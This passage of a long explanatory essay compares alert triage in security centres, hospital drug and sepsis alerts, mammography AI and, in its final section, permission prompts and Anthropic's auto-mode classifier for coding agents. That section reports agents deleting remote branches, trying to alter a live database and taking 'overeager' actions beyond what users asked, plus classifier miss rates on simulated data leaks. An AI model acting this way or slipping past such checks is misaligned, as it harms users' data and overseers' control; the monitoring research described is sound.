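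Analysts' decisions also depend on the consequences of mistakes. Some interviewees whose centres served outside customers described pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of seeming incompetent or incurring a fine. An escalated alert may therefore reflect the penalty for missing an attack more than the analyst's actual suspicion.

Kokulu and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. (They write in the paper's introduction that none of the 18 considered false positives a major issue, but their results contradict this.) The most common complaint was that staff didn't know enough about the devices on their network. Among those who answered the question, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised it.

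The two studies are probably compatible. If Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees took "false positive" to mean a mistake by the detector, they would not have counted benign triggers. Their main complaint is also closely related to benign triggers, because an analyst who doesn't know what a machine is for can't tell whether its odd behaviour is innocent. All 18 also said they adjusted their rules by hand after false positives, so some may have had the problem under control. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive this way if he were willing to miss some real attacks.

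### Right answers without reasons

Most of this research relies on analysts' descriptions of their own work. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) instead observed analysts at work. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at a European centre six cases that the centre's systems had flagged some weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain why in writing.

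They made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60 decisions. They gave a wrong or vague explanation for another 35 and none for the remaining three.

The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who dismissed every alarm would have scored 67%. The paper's list of cases gives four of the six as false alarms, although a footnote calls one of those four a true alarm. On the two cases listed as true alarms, the analysts recognised the threat 19 out of 24 times, called the alarm false four times and left one question blank.

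The analysts probably knew more than their explanations showed. They had about five minutes per case and little practice at writing down their reasoning, and the researchers rejected answers such as "everything is normal" that would be no use to a colleague. But some analysts confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal, and many complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or in the centre's database of equipment. Neither confidence nor years of experience predicted good explanations.

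Even a correct decision is hard for others to check if the analyst gives no reason for it. If the analyst escalates the alert, the next tier has to start the investigation again, and if the analyst closes it, nobody can tell later whether the decision was a judgement or a guess. Intuition is also least reliable when a new attack looks like a familiar harmless event.

Reviewers who receive a flag without a reason have little except intuition to go on. The best reason to attach seems to be a fact that settles the matter. In one case, the alarms came from a scheduled scan, and analysts could look up the computer in the equipment database and find that it was the company's own scanner. All 12 analysts judged this case correctly, and eight explained why. In another, the alarms came from software developers whose traffic the company allowed under an internal arrangement not described in the logs.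 Eleven analysts judged this case correctly, but only one could explain why.

The experiment didn't compare alarms with and without reasons, so this is an inference from a few cases. Supplying reasons could also backfire. Some participants copied the alarm's name or the software's output into the space for their explanation. If a flag comes with a reason, a reviewer could copy it into their report in the same way, and a supervisor may assume that the reviewer checked it.

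### The Target breach of 2013

The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study misjudged real threats in a short exercise with no backlog, so a dismissed alarm isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. The theft of customer data from Target, an American retail chain, is a good case for trying to distinguish misjudgement from fatigue. Yang and colleagues and Alahmadi and colleagues both cite it as an example of unheeded warnings.

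The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million people. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the events from press reports and expert analyses:

- **12 November.** Intruders enter Target's network, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor.
- **Around 28 November.** Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server.
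- **30 November.** A detector made by the company FireEye raises alerts about the same server, as the intruders install software for moving stolen data out.
- **2 December.** The intruders update that software, which sets off more alerts, and the data begins to leave.
- **12 December.** The US Justice Department tells Target about suspicious activity involving cards used at its stores.
- **15 December.** Target confirms the intrusion and removes most of the malicious software.

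The alerts were therefore correct and early enough to be useful. Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* quotes a press report that also places the first alert before any card data had left the network.

The evidence that fatigue caused the failure is weak. The committee suggests only that staff could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alerts often, and it doesn't report how often it did. Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), in *Written Testimony*, told the senators that the company logged more than a billion events a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred for the operations centre. Staff then opened dozens of cases for further assessment. A few hundred events is still a long list, but a small fraction of the 13,800 alerts a day left over at the supercomputing centre.

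Mulligan testified that security professionals had evaluated some of the intruders' activity. A spokeswoman quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* said that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Target made these statements about its own failure while it was still investigating, but they suggest that staff misjudged the alerts rather than left them unread.

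Several other causes have better support. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", gave staff little reason to treat it as urgent. The detector had reportedly identified where the stolen data was going, which would have been a much better reason to act. The alert also had to pass between two teams. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how staff at a centre in Bangalore noticed it and escalated it to a centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted.

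The detector could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common because most centres have learned from false alarms not to let a detector interrupt business. False alarms may therefore have contributed to the breach even if everyone on duty that week was paying attention.

Staff may still have discounted this alert because similar ones had been harmless. Some people would call that fatigue, but it would also be a sensible use of experience if the alert gave them nothing else to go on. Settling the question would require the record of earlier alerts with the same name and the time staff spent on this one, but the committee's report contains neither.

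### Advisories and threat hunting

In computer security, a *threat advisory* is a category warning that describes a kind of attack, often with the organisations most at risk and the signs to look for. The Senate Commerce Committee cites a press report that Visa published two, in April and August 2013, about software that criminals were using against retailers to read card details from the memory of payment terminals. Criminals used the same technique on Target's terminals a few months later.

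The committee lists closer attention to such warnings among the steps that could have protected Target, but doesn't establish whether anyone there acted on them. An advisory could have made the alert more worrying, though it could not have identified the infected server. Unknown software on a retailer's server is a greater concern when criminals are known to be attacking retailers. Similarly, in the pharmacy example, a weak monitor became useful within the category covered by the warning.

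Analysts can also act on an advisory without waiting for an alert, by searching their own logs for the signs it describes (*threat hunting*). One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees recalled the WannaCry outbreak, in which malicious software spread rapidly between organisations. Researchers quickly published blog posts about how it spread, and his team found cases before any detector had a rule for it. General knowledge of a new threat nearly always comes before a flag for it, because somebody has to understand the threat to write the rule.

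At the supercomputing centre, someone used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The monitor missed it, so the staff wrote a rule to detect mining. The rule later detected mining by an insider and raised a single alert.

Advisories can be as overwhelming as alerts. In Kokulu and colleagues' interviews, 11 people found the threat information they received useful, but five said that some sources sent them too much irrelevant material. One centre's collection had grown from 17 to 20 terabytes in two months, and its staff were trying to filter out half of it.

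A warning can also lead to a very large number of flags. In late 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Outside testers then scanned the supercomputing centre's network for it and set off about 2.5 million harmless alerts. These made up 17% of all alerts in the later period and were more than 2,000 times as numerous as alerts from successful attacks.

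None of these studies measured how many attacks hunting finds, or how much work it takes to find one. That makes it hard to know how a centre should divide its time between hunting and answering alerts.

### How breaches come to light

Yang and colleagues matched the alerts to the 11 successful attacks that the supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The monitoring tool revealed seven of them. Users noticed two, and the other two were discovered through other people or tools, such as a mailing list for network administrators. The four attacks that the monitor did not reveal all involved stolen accounts, which are hard to detect on a network where researchers legitimately log in from all over the world.

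Seven out of 11 would be a hit rate of 64%, but the real rate may well be lower because the list contains only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. When the monitor raised an alert, it mostly reacted to what intruders did once inside, such as scanning other computers, rather than to the break-in.

Target learned of its breach from the government. Visa's testimony to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 113-531*) describes one way outsiders can discover such thefts. Banks and card networks search millions of transactions for a shop where many fraud victims had earlier made normal purchases. This requires no access to the shop's network, but it works only after thieves have started using the cards.

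Two cases, a research centre and a retailer, can't show how most breaches are discovered, but they suggest that outside reports are valuable because users and banks can notice what a monitor misses. The pharmacy could give customers an easy way to report a bad answer, and some reports would concern the two bad answers a day that its monitor misses. Unlike spot checks on unflagged answers, these reports would use few of the reviewers' 200 checks, though they would sometimes come too late to help the customer.

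### AI that screens the alerts

Centres already let software handle some alerts without a person. The router at the supercomputing centre acts only on patterns that its staff consider highly reliable. Even so, about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, such as scans by testers the centre had authorised.

AI could in principle close harmless alerts, rank the rest, combine related ones and write summaries for analysts. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on these uses up to spring 2026, focusing on 87 core studies. Only a small share of these tested a system in a working centre, and most of the research on combining alerts used public test data or simulations. The survey found comparatively little evidence that the systems stay effective under real conditions.

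The field evidence includes a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. Ndichu and colleagues class the trial separately from peer-reviewed field studies because its evidence comes from the vendor. For systems that filter alerts, they recommend training on older alerts, testing on newer ones, and reporting how much the queue shrinks at a fixed rate of missed attacks. For language models, they recommend measuring invented statements and the change in investigation time.

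The centre that Moosmann and colleagues studied was also at an early stage, with no AI system in operation in April 2025. Five of the 12 analysts said they used AI but felt unsafe doing so, and the other seven didn't use it.

Accuracy and time saved mean little without the number of missed attacks. A program that closed every alert at the supercomputing centre unread would have been right 99.99% of the time and saved all of the analysts' time. But a single centre can hardly measure missed attacks. The later period contained only three successful attacks in 19 months of alerts, so a program that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of attacks in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. Planting simulated attacks among the real alerts, as Kersten and colleagues did in their experiment, gives researchers more cases to count, though known attacks may be easier to simulate than unknown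 ones.

Miss rates per alert can also be misleading. Suppose a program wrongly closes 10% of the alerts from real attacks, and its mistakes are independent. Analysts would still have seen about 990 of the 1,101 alerts about the database server. The insider who was earning cryptocurrency set off only one alert, so the program would have had a one in ten chance of hiding that case completely.

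## Medical alerts and computer marks on mammograms

Security teams rarely find out whether an alert they dismissed was a real attack. Hospitals can more easily check dismissed alerts, because a patient's records show what the doctor knew at the time and what happened afterwards.

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Each alert flags one prescription, and the doctor can either cancel the order or *override* the alert, which means going ahead anyway.

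### How often doctors override drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for alerts about harmful interactions between two drugs.

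These rates would be harmless if most of the alerts were unnecessary. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors went back through the charts and judged whether each override was appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the same combination safely. They approved anything from 29% to 100% of overrides, depending on the study. The type of alert made a large difference, as in these figures from a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include:

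| What the alert was about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed, which was about 6% for allergy alerts and 69% for kidney alerts. We therefore can't judge an alert, or the doctors who dismiss it, by the override rate alone.

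The judgements of whether overrides were appropriate are not very reliable either, because each study set its own criteria. Among studies of interaction alerts in intensive care, the share of overrides judged appropriate was 0% in one study and 82% in another. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that doctors who override an alert may still act on it later by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test. In that study's survey, 88% of respondents rated the alerts moderately to very useful, although doctors overrode most of them.

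Researchers often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but few measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue in a measurable way. They argue that fatigued doctors should dismiss all types of alert at similar rates, while rates that vary by type suggest that doctors are misjudging particular alerts. The outpatient figures are mixed. The rates for allergy, age and kidney alerts are nearly identical, as expected with fatigue, but doctors dismissed duplicate-drug alerts far less often, so they were evidently still reading some alerts.

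There is little evidence that drug interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed. They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. However, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, found that prescribing software as a whole was associated with fewer medication errors.

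### Removing alerts and ranking them

If doctors ignore alerts because there are too many, removing the less important ones should make them pay more attention to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried this in January 2014 by switching off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Doctors and other staff cancelled 5.3% of the orders that set off alerts before the change, and still only 7.4% after it.

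Staff did not accept a larger share of the other types of alert. Among orders with a single alert, they accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug alerts both before and after the change, and the share of allergy alerts they accepted fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% (398 of 19,217) before the change to 3.9% (175 of 4,461) afterwards, but this may be because intermediate alerts were removed, not because staff paid more attention. If severe alerts were just as common before the change, and staff accepted them just as often, then staff must have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts. Removing those would by itself raise the average to 3.9%. The study reports that it could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period.

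Choosing alerts to suit a particular setting may work better than removing them by the vendor's severity label. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that showed only alerts for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The rate at which patients received these combinations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from adding alerts rather than removing them.

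A hospital can also keep its alerts and make the serious ones look different. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) studied 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and put a *hard stop* on the most dangerous combinations, so that doctors could not simply click past the alert. Doctors there accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The hard stop makes that unsurprising, so the results for moderately severe alerts are more informative. Doctors accepted 29% of these at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, but it seems likely that doctors used the severity ranking to decide which alerts to take seriously.

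Hard stops are dangerous when the flag is wrong. In a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia, a nearly unavoidable alert stopped doctors from combining a blood thinner with a certain antibiotic 57% of the time, compared with 14% under standard practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

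### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Drug alerts follow fairly simple rules, but hospitals also use statistical models to flag patients at risk of *sepsis*, a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment can save lives. The software company Epic Systems released one such model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

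*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 33%, less than twice the 18% that alerts on the same number of randomly chosen stays would have caught.

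The alerts were even less useful than this implies, because staff had often already recognised the sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. This common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what clinicians already suspected. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated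 Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a similar combined figure of 0.65 from three studies.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Yet its precision was still only 13% to 26% with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases. Michigan took part in both studies:

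| At Michigan | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2018–2019 | 6.6% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Second version, 2024–2025 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |

The hit rate nearly doubled with no increase in false alarms, but precision hardly changed because sepsis was rarer among the patients in the second study. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. Staff could reasonably have felt that the new alarm was wrong about as often as the old one, even though it missed far fewer patients.

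These figures count each hospital visit once, but staff see repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, and more than 100 still used the original.

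### Marks that did not help radiologists

A sepsis alert flags a patient for staff to check. *Computer-aided detection* is more specific, because it marks suspicious spots on a medical image for the radiologist to examine. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for *mammograms*, which are X-ray images of the breast. By 2015 US radiologists used it for most screening mammograms, at a cost of over $400 million a year.

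Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, studied 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Facilities that adopted computer marks found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting them and 4.20 afterward. Across all facilities, the area under the curve was lower with the marks (0.871) than without them (0.919), and biopsies became more common. They concluded that the marks made radiologists less accurate.

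*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) also found no benefit, although digital images had replaced film and the systems might have improved after 2002. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, the study compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with marks and 129,807 that they read without. Hit rates and false-alarm rates did not differ. Radiologists with marks found more *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancers. Neither study assigned the marks at random, so differences between facilities or patients could have hidden a benefit, though probably not a large one.

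The rarity of cancer explains part of the failure. With 4.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, if a system marked every cancer and only one healthy scan in ten, 4% of the scans it marked would show cancer. People also miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, which *The message matters* describes as a *low-prevalence effect*. The paper cites estimates that radiologists miss 20% to 40% of cancers at the first screening. A correct mark should help people find rare targets, and in experiments it does.

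But marks also affect how people read the rest of the image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found in the laboratory that people who were shown marks missed more of the unmarked targets than people who were shown none. Kunar and colleagues also found in experiments that correct marks help and incorrect ones do harm. People seem to take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there, much as readers may trust a headline with no fact-check tag.

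Whether marks help overall depends on how these two effects balance. Suppose a mark raises the chance of spotting a marked cancer by *g*, and the presence of marks lowers the chance of spotting an unmarked one by *c*. If the system marks a share *h* of cancers, the change in the share that people find is

$$h\,g - (1-h)\,c$$

which is positive only if *h* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). A radiologist would have spotted many of the marked cancers anyway, so *g* may be small. If it were 5 percentage points and *c* were 20, the system would have to mark more than 80% of cancers just to break even.

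Showing the marks only after people have searched the mammogram themselves can reduce the harm. In one experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), some people searched each mammogram before the marks appeared, while others saw the marks from the start. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the marks, but few did.

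Researchers have also combined the marks with general statements about the system, with conflicting results. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people found cancers better after reading that the system could make mistakes. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports that people made worse decisions when told how accurate the marks were. This is speculation, but a warning about mistakes might encourage people to search for themselves, while an accuracy figure might encourage them to defer to the marks or give up on them. The participants in the second experiment had no medical training, and 6% of their images contained a cancer, about ten times the rate in screening, so radiologists might respond differently.

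### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings, as the older systems did.

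*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, shown below with the detection rates cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

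| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, and did 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

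The result for interval cancers is weaker than some of the publicity suggests. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12% reduction, with a margin of error from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, with a limit of 20%. It succeeded, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers present these counts only as descriptions.

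The hit rate is the share of all cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening found. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. So radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, there would be only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for more than two years. Some may be dangerous cancers found early, and others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would test this better, since finding cancers early should leave fewer to find next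 time.

### Better detection or better use of readers

MASAI's scores can explain the reduced workload. If radiologists did 44% less reading, about 12% of the scans must have had two readers, ignoring any extra readings to settle disagreements. These scans seem to have been well chosen. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening in Norway. If the same was true in Sweden, the 120 top-scoring scans among 1,000 women would contain 5.6 of the 6.4 cancers found, and the other 880 would contain 0.8. A second reader would be about 50 times as likely to see one of those cancers in a top-scoring scan as in one of the others.

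But sending the second reader to the right scans can't explain why radiologists found more cancers. Every scan in the control group had two readers, and no scan in the AI group routinely had more. If each radiologist had read as well as before, removing the second reader from most scans could only have reduced the number of cancers found, so something must have improved how the radiologists read the scans.

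The marks are an obvious candidate, because newer AI may recognise cancers that the old software and the radiologists missed. In the Norwegian study, the same version of Transpara gave its top score to 45% of the mammograms of women who later had interval cancers, although radiologists had cleared those women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than conventional reading, so AI can help even when its marks do not influence the first two readers.

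The scores could also have improved the reading. If radiologists know that a scan scored 10, they know that the chance of cancer is about one in 21 instead of one in 156, which may counteract the low-prevalence effect. They may also read better when they have fewer scans to read. In both cases, the improvement would come partly from giving them fewer scans with a higher rate of cancer, rather than from showing them where on the image to look.

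MASAI can't separate these explanations, because the scores, the marks and the new reading rule were used together for every woman in the AI group. A trial could separate them by adding two groups, one with marks but two readers for every scan, and one with scores and the new rule but no marks. Comparing MASAI with the older US studies doesn't settle the question either, because the software had improved a great deal by the time of MASAI and the studies made different comparisons. The US studies compared radiologists with and without marks, while MASAI compared AI support with two radiologists per scan.

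The trial also had a human read every scan, however low its score. The pharmacy's staff can open only 2% of the answers, so nobody would check an answer with a low score. A screening programme that left scans scoring below 10 unread would miss about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women that a single radiologist had a chance to find.

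## Approval prompts and automatic checks for coding agents

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every scan, but companies that make coding agents now let software approve most actions without human review. A *coding agent* is a language model with tools that let it edit a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer, as well as suggest code. Some of its mistakes are hard to undo. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's log of its own agents' mistakes. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database.

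The usual safeguard is a *permission prompt*. The agent proposes a command, the program pauses to show it, and the developer approves or rejects it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that prompt for approval while the agent works. Most prompt for every command or call, and a few prompt only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

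Like a flag, an approval prompt concerns one particular action. But if every action gets a prompt, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%, and precision equals the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, so is one prompted command in 1,000. Such a prompt makes the developer stop, but it gives no more information about risk than the line "this assistant can make mistakes" under each of the pharmacy's answers. Real programs are slightly more selective. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, doesn't ask for approval before reading files in the project, so a prompt at least means that the action might change something or reach the network.

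### How people respond to constant prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the override rates for drug alerts, this figure means little by itself, and Anthropic accepts that most commands are probably safe and routine. But it argues that many people are clicking by reflex, noting that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. That suggests people read the plans. However, developers can reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to build something, and a single command gives them much less to disagree with.

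Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off all approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar behaviour in 290 user reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a developer might get a prompt to approve running a setup script. The command looks routine, but they would have to open the script to see what it does.

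### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The researchers also gave the same commands to the *classifier*, the AI model that decides which actions to block in Claude Code's *auto mode*.

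The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so people and software tended to miss the same ones, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous than others.

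The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. The testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

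Rarity and distraction probably explain more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no professional software background supervised an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The comparison group, who approved or rejected every action, blocked about 60% of the seven, judging by Yan's published figures. Their job was much easier because they had no code to write at the same time and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal.

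Anthropic's study has other limits. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so approving a strange command in a disposable environment may have seemed harmless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each person also saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a seventh of the people catch nearly all of them. In the second case, an employer could assign the reviewing to the careful people. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in these sessions, and a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

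The study's biggest gap is that no group of testers saw only the commands the classifier had flagged. It compares people who get uninformative prompts with a classifier that works alone, so it can't show how well people would do with good flags.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and it has since become the default for interactive sessions in general. In this mode, a classifier checks actions before they run, except for read-only actions and some other routine ones.

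The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Its instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders, and it has to judge whether the user authorised the particular action.

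In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

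Adding the second stage leads to more misses but far fewer false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would flag about 850 harmless actions and nine dangerous ones in every 10,000, a precision of 1%. Both stages together would flag about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, a precision of 17%. At that precision, Manzey and colleagues' participants mostly investigated alarms when they could check them. A developer prompted only about these flagged actions would see 48 prompts instead of 10,000.

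The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% figure may also be too low, because Anthropic took the cases from actions that an employee had rejected or someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after tests by the safety company Apollo Research, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

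Auto mode doesn't show most of its flags to a person. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval, or ends the session if there is no user to ask.

This means a single false alarm causes little disruption, and people are called in mostly when something goes wrong repeatedly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to collect 20 blocks. The real number is probably lower, since an agent that retries a harmless action may be wrongly blocked each time. Once control returns to the developer, they must again answer prompts that don't separate the risky actions from the rest.

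### Harm in real sessions

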